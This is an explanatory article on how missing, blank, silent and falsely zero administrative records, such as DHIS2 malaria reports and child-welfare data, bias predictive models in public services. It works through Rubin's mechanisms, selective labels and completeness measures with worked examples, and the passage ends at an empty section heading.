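# How missing administrative data misleads predictions in public services, and how to detect it before deployment

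## Administrative records and the three kinds of missing data

Administrative data are the records that public bodies make while running a service, such as a clinic's test results, a school's attendance, an employer's payroll returns or a family's application for a benefit. They are not collected for research, but governments now train predictive systems on them because they already exist, cover large populations and are added to all the time. A ministry of health may forecast how much malaria medicine each district will need. A welfare agency may rank families by the risk of harm to a child, or claims by the risk of fraud. A cash-transfer programme may use a household's possessions and the state of its housing to estimate its income when it has no payslips, a method known as a proxy means test.

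Developers build such a system from past cases. Each case has features, which are the model's inputs (such as the district, the month and the rainfall), and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model should predict. During training, software adjusts the model until its predictions from the features come close to the labels. In a malaria forecast, the label is the number of cases recorded in a database, which can differ from the number of people who had malaria.

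Missing records do the most damage when the chance that a record exists depends on what the system should predict. Suppose clinics stop reporting when malaria is at its worst. A model trained on the reports that arrived will underestimate bad months, and testing it on other reports from the same source will not reveal the error, because the bad months are missing there too. ADR UK, a partnership that opens British public records to researchers, advises users to consider the conditions and mechanisms that produced the data before analysing them. For health data, that means looking first at how clinics produce their reports.

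### From a finger-prick to the national database

In a routine health information system, facilities count the services they provide and report the totals upward, usually every month. Many ministries keep the totals in District Health Information Software 2 (DHIS2), an open-source platform from the University of Oslo. For example, a child with a fever might test positive for malaria on a rapid diagnostic test at a small public clinic. *Concordance of rapid diagnostic test results* (Konaté-Touré, Ngufor and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reporting process. Staff write the result by hand in a paper register, add up the register on a summary form at the end of the month, and send the form to the district office, where someone types the totals into DHIS2. Some districts check the form first, and the national office may run further checks afterwards.

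A test result can go unrecorded. *Producing routine malaria data* (Okello, Molyneux and colleagues, 2019) followed the paperwork in four Kenyan health facilities over 18 months. In one facility, staff also tested patients outside the laboratory and had an improvised book for the results. A health worker explained that at night "some people will assume it's not there and just do the tests only". In another, nurses saw some patients in the waiting bay and sent them to the laboratory and then straight to the pharmacy, while the outpatient register stayed in the consulting room. A confirmed case should have appeared in the outpatient, laboratory and treatment registers, but it often appeared in only one or two of them.

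A result can also change when it is recorded. Support staff with no training in record-keeping copied diagnoses from patients' booklets into the register, and when they could not read the handwriting, they inferred the likely diagnosis from experience. When printed registers ran out, staff ruled their own with only the columns that the monthly report required. One improvised laboratory register had 10 of the standard 25 columns, so the other 15 are not available as features for a model.

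To measure how often recorded results are wrong, Lindblade, Mpimbaza and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting*, had research assistants photograph about 102,000 tests in 64 facilities in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda. An outside panel then read the photographs without knowing what the clinic had recorded. Depending on the country, 5.1% to 7.3% of results were recorded as positive when the panel saw a negative or invalid test. The opposite error was rarer, at 0.7% to 3.7%. The assistants worked mostly during the facilities' main opening hours, so they would have missed most unlogged night tests like those in Kenya.

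At the end of the month, staff add the child's record to the totals on a monthly form. Konaté-Touré and colleagues compared the totals at each step in the same 64 facilities. The registers held 58,304 positive tests, the monthly forms 62,903 and DHIS2 62,761. Adding up the registers therefore raised the count by about 8%, while typing the forms into the database changed it by a fraction of a percent. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these totals, but the forms and DHIS2 also matched most closely on a measure that counts errors in both directions. The weak step is therefore the tally, which staff do by hand, line by line, for a long list of indicators. Agreement was best in Benin, of the four countries, where staff keep the used test cassettes and compare them with the register at monthly meetings. The researchers chose only facilities that had sent in more than 75% of their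 monthly reports over the previous two years, so the results describe facilities that report fairly regularly.

A total also hides whether the underlying records are complete. For January 2015, one of the Kenyan facilities reported 295 confirmed cases from its outpatient registers and the same number from its laboratory, even though the laboratory register had no entries for two days of that month. Another facility's laboratory report was missing altogether.

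The last losses happen inside the software. According to DHIS2's manual for administrators, *Configure metadata (Metadata Management app)*, a facility can enter data on a form only if an administrator has assigned the form to it, and an administrator can close a form to editing a set number of days after the reporting period ends, which prevents late corrections. DHIS2 also does not store zeros by default. A clinic that typed "0" for malaria and a clinic that typed nothing leave the same empty cell, unless someone has switched on zero storage for that item. In the forum thread *WHO DQA tool and Zeros not storing in DHIS2*, a user asked whether switching it on would restore earlier zeros. It would not, so someone would have to enter them again.

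### Four different faults

People tend to call all of these faults "missing data" or "poor data quality". Grouping them together causes trouble later, because a check that catches one fault can miss another.

A blank value is an empty cell in a report that arrived. For example, a clinic sends its form but leaves the line for positive tests in young children empty. A report is missing, along with all its cells, when the deadline has passed and a facility on the ministry's list has not sent its form. That facility is silent for the month. In *Data quality review* (2020), the World Health Organization's toolkit for checking facility data, reviewers use separate measures for whether forms arrive and whether particular items are filled in. They also count non-zero values and non-missing values in separate analyses, which is necessary too because of how DHIS2 handles zeros.

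The third kind of missing data is a coverage gap, where people or sites have no record at all. The parents may have bought tablets from a shop, or the clinic may be private and never have been on the ministry's list. No cell is empty and no report is overdue, so the database gives no sign that anything is missing. Alma Economics' *Technical review of methods for missing data* (2022), written for the UK's statistics office, notes that these gaps arise in administrative data when whole groups have no contact with a service. Research offers limited help with this problem. Of the 170 papers that Alma Economics reviewed in full, 17 dealt with units missing as a whole, and only one of those used administrative data.

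A false value, such as an over-reported count, differs from all of these because the record exists but is wrong. Arsenault, Yakob and colleagues (2021), in *Using health management information system data*, found that 2,425 Ethiopian facilities had reported 1,516,368 deliveries for 2015, while their own registers listed 1,423,723. This 6.5% excess is measurement error, which methods for filling gaps do not correct. An auditor finds it by going back to the registers and computing a verification factor, the register count divided by the reported count. A false zero, meaning a zero or "no" that appears because nobody recorded the event, is harder to classify because it looks like a value but is actually missing data.

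The faults are distinct, but one pressure can cause several of them. An overloaded clinic skips entries, and it may also give the monthly tally to temporary staff who miscount. Konaté-Touré and colleagues found that busier facilities in Nigeria over-reported more, although there was no such pattern in the direction of error in Uganda. Pressure to account for medicines can have a similar effect. Ministries and donors compare the number of positive tests with the number of treatments a clinic gives out, and Lindblade and colleagues think it plausible that some staff record negative tests as positive to make the numbers match. After their assistants arrived in Côte d'Ivoire, the share of tests that study facilities reported as positive fell from 85.3% to 68.2%, while it rose slightly in comparison facilities. The fall is consistent with deliberate misrecording, but also with staff taking more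 care while observed. Okello and colleagues saw little deliberate manipulation in Kenya. Whether or not the errors are deliberate, an analyst who finds false values at a facility has some reason to suspect gaps there too.

### Rubin's three mechanisms

When the fault is a missing value, the next question is why it is missing. The standard vocabulary goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, whose *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) set out conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. Later authors built a three-way classification on those conditions.

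Some notation makes the classification exact. Let Y be the value of interest, such as a facility's malaria cases in one month. Let X be all the information, such as district, size and time of year, that the analyst has for every facility, including those that did not report. Let R = 1 if Y was recorded and R = 0 if it was not. The mechanism is P(R = 1 | X, Y), the probability that a value is recorded given X and the value itself.

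Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1).

Data are missing completely at random when every record has the same chance of being missing. A disk fault that wipes a tenth of the reports, regardless of their source or content, would qualify. Real examples are hard to find. Alma Economics lists poor infrastructure and a lack of training as possible causes. That looks doubtful in a health system, because clinics without electricity or trained clerks tend to be in remote, poor places, where malaria is seldom the same as elsewhere.

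Data are missing at random (MAR) if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded data account for it. Suppose clinics without internet send their forms by motorbike and often miss the deadline, and the ministry knows which clinics these are. The data are MAR if, among these clinics, a form reporting 300 cases is as likely to arrive on time as one reporting 30.

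Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if P(R = 1 | X, Y), the probability that a value is recorded, still depends on the value Y itself after the analyst has allowed for X. For example, if an outbreak fills the waiting room of a clinic with only one nurse, the nurse has no time to count cases, so the months with the highest numbers are the ones without a report. DHIS2 provides an extreme example because it does not store zeros by default, so the chance of a record is automatically 0 when Y = 0.

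The line between MAR and MNAR matters so much because of a short piece of algebra. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of Y among the facilities that reported is

P(Y | X, R = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y) / P(R = 1 | X).

Under MAR the last two terms are equal and cancel, so among facilities with the same X, those that reported are representative of those that did not. Under MNAR the terms do not cancel, and facilities that reported differ from those that did not in the quantity the model should predict, even when they have the same X.

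Not all textbooks define these terms the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's paper did not mention MCAR, and that his condition for MAR concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could occur. Seaman and colleagues call Rubin's version "realised" MAR and the stricter one "everywhere" MAR. The stricter version applies here because a forecasting system keeps receiving reports after its developers have finished, with gaps in new places each month. The formulas above express this version for the simple case in which only Y can be missing.

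### How one more variable can change the kind

The definition of MAR refers to X, the variables that happened to be recorded. Whether a gap is MNAR therefore depends on which variables were recorded.

For example, in a hypothetical district of 100 clinics, half are in areas that are flooded one month. Floods bring mosquitoes, so high malaria counts are common there. Floods also cut roads, so fewer forms reach the district office. Within each area, flooded or not, a clinic with a high count is just as likely to get its form through as a clinic with a low one.

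| Area | Clinics with a high count | Clinics with a low count | Chance that a form arrives | High counts received | Low counts received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded | 40 | 10 | 40% | 16 | 4 |
| Dry | 10 | 40 | 90% | 9 | 36 |
| Whole district | 50 | 50 | 65% on average | 25 | 40 |

An analyst who doesn't know about the flood has 65 reports, of which 25 (38%) show a high count, while the true share is 50%. Across the district, half of the high counts arrived and 80% of the low ones, so the chance that a count is recorded depends on its value, and the data are MNAR. With a flood map, the analyst can separate the two areas. In the flooded area, 16 of 20 reports (80%) are high, and in the dry area, 9 of 45 (20%) are high. Each area has half of the clinics, so the analyst can average the two percentages to get the correct figure of 50%. The same forms are missing, but the data are MAR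 when X includes the flood.

The extra variable has to be available even for clinics that did not report. A satellite map of flooding meets this requirement, but a line about road conditions on the monthly form does not, because it is missing whenever the form is. Gaps that were MAR can also stop being MAR when a variable is removed, for example when staff cut a register down to the columns that the monthly report needs, or when an agency deletes a field before sharing the data.

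Which variable to look for depends on a theory of why reports go missing. In guidance on administrative health data, summarised by the University of New South Wales (UNSW), Jialing Lin and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram, with arrows from each supposed cause to its effects, so that others can question the assumptions. In the invented district, arrows run from the flood to the malaria count and from the flood to the missing form, and none runs from the count to the form. If a heavy caseload also keeps the overworked nurse from filing the form, an arrow runs from the count to the form as well. A flooded clinic with 300 cases is then less likely to report than a flooded clinic with 30, so using the flood map removes only part of the error.

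## What a gap in the records does to a prediction

The first step in judging a gap is to write down both what the system should predict and what the data record, since the two are seldom the same.

| The system should predict | The data record | A case drops out when |
|---|---|---|
| Children ill with malaria | Positive tests in facility reports | the parents buy tablets from a shop, or the clinic's form never arrives |
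| A household's income | Wages on an employer's payroll return | the work is informal |
| Harm to a child | The agency's removal of a child from home | nobody refers the family |
| Damaged streets and rat infestations | Complaints to a city hotline | residents do not call |

The difference between the first two columns is usually unknown, because nobody directly measures what is in the first. New York City is an exception for a few kinds of problem, such as street damage and rodent activity. Residents report these to the city's 311 hotline, and city inspectors also rate them, partly on a fixed schedule. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million complaints from 2021 to 2023 with about a million inspection ratings. They tried to discard every inspection prompted by a complaint, since those would have the same bias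 as the complaints.

A neighbourhood may log more complaints than another because its streets are worse or because its residents are quicker to call, and complaints alone cannot show which. Predictions from a model trained on both complaints and inspections correlated 5.3 times more strongly with real ratings than those from a model trained only on complaints. This ratio does not show that the better model was accurate, but it does show that complaints alone were a poor guide. Among neighbourhoods in the same condition, those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents complained more. A city that trained its model only on complaints would therefore tend to send repair crews to the wrong places. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained on official crime records may learn how people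 report crime and how institutions look for it, as well as where it happens.

Administrative data can be missing a label, a feature or a person's entire record. Finding people with no record requires an outside source, such as a survey. For missing labels and features, algebra shows how the gap affects the prediction.

### Blank labels change the odds

Let Y = 1 for a case and Y = 0 for a non-case. As before, X stands for the features, and R = 1 means that the label was recorded. A model can learn only from rows with R = 1, so with enough data it will learn P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) when the ministry wants P(Y = 1 | X). The earlier formula from Bayes' rule holds both for Y = 1 and for Y = 0. Dividing one expression by the other removes the common term P(R = 1 | X) and leaves the odds, which are the chance of being a case divided by the chance of not being one:

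recorded odds = true odds × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X, Y = 0).

The last fraction is the chance that a case gets a label, divided by the chance that a non-case does. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and staff record labels for 40% of cases and 80% of non-cases. Of 1,000 people, 200 are cases, of whom 80 have a label, and 800 are non-cases, of whom 640 have one. A model trained on the 720 labelled people learns a risk of 11%, because 80 of them are cases. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the true odds of 0.25 by 0.4/0.8 gives odds of 0.125, which is a risk of 11%.

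Completeness alone is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the predicted risk will be. In the example, 72% of the labels exist, yet the predicted risk is little more than half the true risk. If a source loses 90% of its labels but loses cases and non-cases at the same rate, the odds stay the same and the estimates only become less precise. A larger sample can restore that precision, but it can't correct the error that arises when cases and non-cases go missing at different rates.

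How much the error matters also depends on how the predictions are used. If the ratio is the same for everyone, it shifts every prediction in the same direction but doesn't change how people rank. A programme that visits the 500 families at highest risk would still pick the right families, but a ministry that adds up the predictions to decide how much medicine to buy would order too little. If the ratio varies, the ranking can be wrong too. A district with a true risk of 20% and a ratio of 0.5 would have a predicted risk of 11%, so it would rank below a district with a true risk of 15% that records cases and non-cases at the same rate.

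An analyst cannot compute the ratio from the recorded labels, because its numerator is the share of all cases that have a label, and the cases without one cannot be counted. Statistical corrections exist, but they require the ratio, or something equivalent, from another source.

### Selective labels

Sometimes an official's decision determines whether a label exists. Researchers call such labels selective, and bail is the standard example. A court may want to predict whether a defendant, if released, would return for trial without committing another crime, but it can observe that outcome only for defendants whom a judge released. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, classify this as an MNAR problem when the judge relied on information missing from the data.

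Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, and 300 of them would abscond or reoffend if released. The judge notices things in court that are not in the files, and releases 120 of those 300 but 560 of the other 700. A model trained on the 680 released defendants, 120 of whom absconded or reoffended, predicts a risk of 18% when the true figure is 30%. If the court then applies the model to everyone, it will underestimate the risk from defendants with this kind of file. The error grows with the judge's skill, because a judge who guessed at random would release both groups at the same rate, making the ratio of release rates in the odds formula 1.

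In a case like this, the agency at least knows which labels are missing, because it has a record of its own decisions. Once someone fills in those labels with "no", the agency can no longer tell which labels were missing.

### False zeros and the two districts

Hospitals commonly do this. In many datasets for predicting illness, a patient whom nobody tested counts as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the recorded label as the true label multiplied by an indicator of testing, which is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest. The recorded label is then 1 only for people who are ill and whom somebody tested. Leaving aside false positives, a model trained on such labels learns

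recorded risk = true risk × share of cases that staff record.

Two invented districts, North and South, each have 10,000 children, of whom 1,000 have malaria in a given month. Clinics record 90% of the cases in North and 50% in South. Every child without a recorded case appears in the data as a "no". The ministry divides 1,400 home visits between the districts in proportion to the predicted number of cases.

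| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded cases | 900 | 500 |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Risk that the model predicts | 9% | 5% |
| Visits that the ministry allocates | 900 | 500 |
| Visits in proportion to need | 700 | 700 |

South loses 200 visits because its clinics keep poorer records. Both predictions are too low, which would matter if they were used to buy medicine, but the fixed number of visits is divided wrongly only because the districts record different shares of their cases. If both recorded 50%, the model would predict 5% for each and the visits would be split correctly.

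Blanks would have distorted the prediction for South about as much as the "no" entries did. If its clinics had left the 500 unrecorded cases blank, the model would have learned from 500 cases among 9,500 children, or 5.3%. But the analyst would have seen the 500 blanks and could have asked about them.

The error can also reinforce itself. Chang and Wiens give the example of heart disease, which doctors test for too rarely in women. A model trained on the resulting records may recommend fewer tests for women, which leaves fewer recorded cases for training the next model.

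### Why a held-out test cannot find the error

Developers usually check a model on a held-out test set, which consists of records they set aside before training. Suppose the ministry holds out the records of 2,000 children from each district. The model predicts 180 cases in North and 100 in South, and the test set contains the same numbers. The model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the recorded frequencies, but its predictions are wrong in both districts because the recorded frequencies differ from the true ones.

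A developer who picks the model with the best test score on these incomplete records will also pick the wrong one. A common score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the recorded outcome, where lower is better. The model trained on the records scores 0.0647. A model that predicts the true 10% risk for every child scores 0.0660, because some illness was never recorded and its predictions therefore look too high. When both models are scored against the children's real illness, the correct model does better, with 0.0900 compared with 0.0913 for the model trained on the records.

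More test data will not help. Chen and colleagues show that as the sample of labelled cases grows, the measured error rate approaches the rate for the kind of case that gets a label, which generally differs from the rate for the whole population. Repeating the test on different random splits of the same records has the same flaw.

Holding out a whole district comes closer to revealing the gap. A model trained only on North would predict 900 cases in South, where the records contain 500. The developer would then know that the two districts differ, but not why. South would have 500 records if it had 1,000 cases and recorded half of them, or if it had about 556 cases and recorded 90%. Balachandar and colleagues used inspections to resolve this ambiguity.

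Fairness checks on the same records have the same weakness. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which deals with municipal complaints in New York, measures fairness by comparing how many complaints the city escalates with how many each area makes. The paper acknowledges that this measure reflects any difference in people's readiness to complain. It cites earlier work by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg that avoids this problem by counting how fast duplicate reports of the same incident arrive, which gives information about reporting itself that a simple count of complaints does not. If a second and third caller soon report the same fallen tree, few incidents in that area probably go unreported.

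Researchers who study these errors face the same obstacle. Real records don't show the true condition of untested patients, so Chang and Wiens had to test their method on simulated data and on real hospital data with simulated testing decisions.

### When missing features look like zeros

Features can have false zeros as well. In the United States, a county government can often see the medical claims of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not those of people with private insurance. A parent whose private insurer paid for addiction treatment has a "0" in the column for treatment episodes, just like a parent who was never treated. In 2018 the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, unfairly targeted poor families because it relied on data about users of public services.

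Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this criticism into a mathematical model. Let z be the true value of a feature, and let ξ be 1 if the county can see it and 0 if it cannot. The recorded value is

x = z · ξ.

The chance that ξ = 1 differs between groups, such as the publicly and the privately insured. The analyst sees x but not ξ, so they can't tell a real zero from a false one. The outcome y is a linear function of the true features, y = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …, and its values in the training data are correct. Only the first feature has false zeros. For most of the proofs, the researchers also assume that the true features have the same distribution in both groups, so any difference in who gets selected comes from the records.

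In this setting the coefficient on the damaged feature shrinks towards zero. With a single feature, if m is the share of values that the county can see, the estimated coefficient is

β × Var(z) / (mean of z² − m × (mean of z)²).

When m = 1, the fraction equals 1 and the estimate is correct. If a feature has mean 2 and variance 4, and the county sees half its values, the fraction is 4/(8 − 2), or 2/3, so the coefficient shrinks by a third. It shrinks because the people with a recorded zero now include some with high values of z and high risk, which makes the feature look less informative than it is.

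With several features, the model also shifts weight to those that correlate with the one missing records. If treatment episodes raise the risk and are positively correlated with unemployment, the coefficient on unemployment rises as more episodes go missing. If the correlation is negative, the coefficient on unemployment falls. This shift partly corrects the prediction, because unemployment stands in for some of the missing treatment history.

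Who gains and who loses depends on how the agency uses the score. Suppose it sets a high cut-off that selects a fixed share of the population. The model has less information about the group with more false zeros, so it gives them scores closer to the average, and usually fewer of them pass the cut-off. The group with fuller records fills the remaining places.

The opposite can also happen. For features with a joint normal distribution, Akpinar and colleagues prove that the group with more false zeros is over-selected at high cut-offs if

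(1/β₁) × Σ βⱼ Cov(z₁, zⱼ) < −c,

where the sum runs over the other features and c is a positive number that depends on the damaged feature, how often it is visible and how well the other features explain it. Otherwise the group is under-selected. The left side is negative when the damaged feature tends to offset the others. Visits to a paediatrician and visits to an internist both point to poor health, for example, but someone with many of one has few of the other. While both are visible they balance out, and hiding one can leave scores more spread out, with more of them above the cut-off.

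To see which case is typical, the researchers took public datasets, generated outcomes from a linear model so that they knew the truth, and replaced between 0% and 90% of one feature with zeros in one group. In census data on 195,665 Californians, hiding education or working hours led to under-selection of the affected group, whether that group was men or women. Hiding prior convictions did the same in COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants. In a German credit dataset, hiding features made little difference. Only hiding defendants' ages clearly led to over-selection, and the researchers call that test somewhat artificial, since nobody would mistake an age of 0 for a real one. The theory allows errors in either direction, but the experiments mostly produced the kind Eubanks feared.

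### Why the usual repairs failed

The standard methods for missing data require data in which missing values are marked. Akpinar and colleagues adapted several of these methods to data in which a zero could be either a true zero or a missing value, and none worked reliably.

Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values and averages the results. Because it had to replace every zero, including the real ones, it added prior convictions to the records of many COMPAS defendants who had none. The group that was previously under-selected was then over-selected.

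Deleting every row with a zero widened the selection gap in the experiment, even though the remaining rows were enough to recover the true coefficients relating need to its causes, as they are in a linear setting. New cases still arrive with false zeros, and a model with the true coefficients treats those zeros as real values. The model trained on the damaged data had at least learned to rely on correlated features. Correct coefficients are therefore not enough if the inputs are still wrong when the model is used.

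Dropping the feature removes real differences along with false ones. Women in the census data worked 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1. Without the hours column, the model selected too many women as high earners and too few men.

The researchers' own method, which corrects the training and then fills in zeros separately for each group, narrowed the gap with no visible loss of accuracy. However, it needs an estimate of how often each group's values go missing, and that estimate assumes values go missing at random within the group. When no values were missing, the procedure still estimated that only 81% were visible, probably because it counted some real zeros as missing values.

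### The county birth records

Akpinar and colleagues also obtained 39,365 birth records from a US county, with 51 features covering demographics, earlier contact with child protection, and the parents' mental and behavioural health. Medicaid covered 28% of the mothers. They predicted whether the county would place each child in foster care within three years. This task imitated Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County that uses such predictions to offer families voluntary support.

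Researchers trained one model on the original data, a second after setting the behavioural-health features to zero for every mother without Medicaid, and a third without those features. They compared the models at overall selection rates of up to 10%, because agencies usually select only a small share of families. In that range, the model trained with the extra zeros selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often than the model trained on the original data. It also selected Black families more often, because Black mothers in the county were more likely to have Medicaid. Removing the features reversed the effect for Medicaid families, but it markedly increased the selection of Black families when the county selected fewer than about 7% of families.

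The original data already lacked much of the health history of privately insured parents, so the experiment measures only the effect of losing what was left, and the researchers suspect that the full effect is larger. The experiment also takes foster placements as correct, although they record what the county did, which may differ from whether a child came to harm. This isolates the effect of the missing features but leaves out any error in the label. If selection brings an offer of help rather than a burden, the families who lose out are those with private insurance and a history of illness that the data doesn't show.

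*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines data that arrive late, such as a patient's race. A value that is missing when an agency checks for disparities may be filled in months later, so the result can depend on when the agency runs the check.

### When missing features do little harm

Even MNAR gaps can be nearly harmless to a prediction's overall accuracy, but only if the gaps are confined to features, the labels are sound, and features go missing in deployment the same way they did in training.

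*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an emergency department that wants to predict severe brain injury, partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a severe injury may be unable to answer, so a blank is a warning sign. This makes it hard to measure the effect of blood thinners, because the patients who answered differ from those who did not. Someone who only wants a good prediction can still treat "no answer" as information and learn how often patients without an answer turn out to have the injury.

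Estimating the risk for given feature values, regardless of whether staff recorded them, generally requires assumptions about the missing values. A model that estimates the risk from the recorded values and the pattern of blanks doesn't need these assumptions, because the training data contain such cases with their outcomes. One approach is to train a separate model for each pattern of blanks. In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, with up to 70% of one feature missing, this approach came very close to the best possible accuracy under every mechanism they tried, including MNAR. Multiple imputation without a marker for missing values did not come as close in the MNAR scenarios.

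*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that filling the gaps by almost any rule, even with a constant, and then training a single, sufficiently flexible model gives the best possible predictions as the data grow without limit. Complete rows almost never contain exactly the values the rule would fill in, so the model can recognise the filled-in rows and treat them separately. The theorem does not apply to small samples. With 20 features that can each be missing, there are more than a million possible patterns of missing values, and most of them will be rare or absent in training.

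The proof also assumes that features vary continuously, so that a real value almost never equals the filler. Counts of hospital stays or convictions violate this assumption because real zeros are common, so a zero no longer identifies a gap. A flexible model can still learn the average risk among everyone with a recorded zero, which is the best it can do on average with that information. But that average can hide effects on particular groups. In the results from Akpinar and colleagues, the false zeros changed which group the agency selected, even though the labels were sound and the pattern was stable.

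### What breaks the harmless case

A change in record-keeping alone can mislead a prediction. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Public health data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and nobody had told the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump with no change in anyone's health.

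Without markers for missing values, such a change can make a good model less accurate than guessing the mean. Zhou and colleagues construct a case in which two features largely cancel each other out. In their example, y = 3x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and x₂ = −3x₁ plus noise, where x₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. A model trained on complete data learns both coefficients correctly. If x₁ then stops arriving and defaults to zero, nothing offsets x₂, and the model's average squared error is five times that of always guessing the mean of y. With larger coefficients, the multiple can be arbitrarily large.

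Zhou and colleagues prove that with markers, the best prediction rule stays the same if values go missing at random or for reasons fully visible in the other features. The proof does not extend to MNAR gaps, where the meaning of a blank can change. If the emergency department started looking up prescriptions in a national database, unconscious patients would no longer have blanks, and a model that had learned to treat a blank as a warning would make misleading predictions for the few patients who still had one. Catoire and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off. A model that uses the pattern of blanks is more accurate while the pattern lasts. A model that correctly ignores the pattern is safer when it may change, but building one requires stronger assumptions.

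Recent methods have not removed this dependence. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) presents models designed to avoid relying on features that will probably be missing, but warns that these can also perform worse if different features are missing after deployment. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) covers the earlier step where developers compare several methods and keep the best. If the gaps in the comparison data differ from those in the data used after deployment, the comparison may favour the wrong method.

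Changing one setting in a health ministry's DHIS2 system can change what an empty cell means. Before an administrator turns on zero storage for an item, an empty cell means "zero or not reported"; afterward, it means only "not reported". A model trained on data from before the change will still treat every later blank as a possible zero.

If the labels are wrong, missing data can mislead a model even when the pattern of gaps stays the same after deployment. In health facility reporting, many features and the label come from the same monthly form, so they tend to go missing together. Suppose overloaded clinics leave half the form blank and count only half their malaria cases. A flexible model will learn that blanks go with low case counts, so it will predict too few cases at those clinics.

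## Measuring which facilities fail to report

An analyst can find gaps like these by making a table with a row for each facility and a column for each month. Each cell holds the reported number, even if it is zero, or "blank" for an empty line, "silent" for a missing report, or "not expected" if the facility was not open or did not offer the service. The table below covers confirmed malaria cases in an invented district.

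| Facility | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, public clinic | 12 | 9 | 14 | 31 | silent | 38 |
| B, public clinic, little malaria | 0 | blank | 0 | blank | 1 | 0 |
| C, hospital | 25 | silent | 22 | silent | 52 | 47 |
| D, opened in March | not expected | not expected | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| E, closed after February | 7 | 5 | not expected | not expected | not expected | not expected |
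| F, private clinic | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |

The district should have received 30 reports and received 21, so its reporting completeness is 70%. Two of the 21 have a blank malaria line, so the district has 19 of the 30 expected malaria values, or 63%. Neither percentage shows that one clinic never reports, or that Clinic A stopped reporting just after its count doubled.

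### Deciding which reports to expect

Completeness depends heavily on the list of facilities. If the analyst drops Clinic F because it has never reported, completeness rises to 88%. If nobody recorded that Clinic E closed, the four months after it closed count as missing reports and completeness falls to 62%. Analysts without a reliable list often assume that the number of facilities expected each month is the largest number that reported in any one month. Here that number is four, which again gives 88%, because a facility that never reports can't raise the maximum.

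Leaving out facilities that send no reports can make data look much more complete than they are. In *A data quality assessment of the first four years of malaria reporting*, Muhoza, Tine and colleagues (2022) studied DHIS2 data on malaria in children under five in Senegal from 2014 to 2017. They had no up-to-date list of facilities for each year, so they excluded any facility that had sent nothing that year. On this measure, completeness among public facilities rose from about 85% to 97.5%, but the number of public facilities counted also rose, from 1,129 to 1,455. Measured against all 1,477 that reported at some point in the four years, completeness in 2014 would have been only about 65%. That measure is harsh, since DHIS2 was still reaching some districts that year, but a model trained on the 2014 data would lack cases from the facilities that did not report, whatever the reason.

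Private facilities are the largest group that analysts leave out. Muhoza and colleagues found 92.7% of Senegal's public facilities in the data but only 15.3% of its private ones, even though the ministry expects both to report. They dropped the private facilities from the rest of the analysis. According to *Vaccination Utilization and Subnational Inequities during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, most countries do not legally require private facilities to report. Calculating completeness twice is therefore useful, once against the reports that the rules require and once against every facility known to be open. A ministry can use the first figure to chase late reports, but the second is a better guide to whose patients a forecast will miss.

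Facility lists also contain errors. Githinji, Oyando and colleagues (2017), in *Completeness of malaria indicator data reporting via the District Health Information Software*, found 10,090 facilities registered in Kenya's DHIS2. Of these, 93 were duplicates with a different spelling, and 36 were totals for several facilities already on the list. A duplicate that nobody uses looks like a facility that fails to report. *Coverage of routine reporting on malaria parasitological testing in Kenya, 2015–2016* linked DHIS2 to Kenya's master facility list by matching facilities on official code and then on name, one county or sub-county at a time, because different places have facilities with similar names.

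Some errors in a facility registry can be found only by visiting the facilities. For *Assessing the quality of data for selected reproductive health indicators*, Huda, Mahmud and colleagues visited 112 facilities drawn from Bangladesh's government registry. Six had closed permanently and seven had merged with another clinic. Facility surveys can supply an independent list, as one did for Senegal, but many of these surveys were part of the US-funded DHS Program. *When health data go dark* reports that the programme's work largely stopped after the 2025 aid cuts.

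### Reports, items and deadlines

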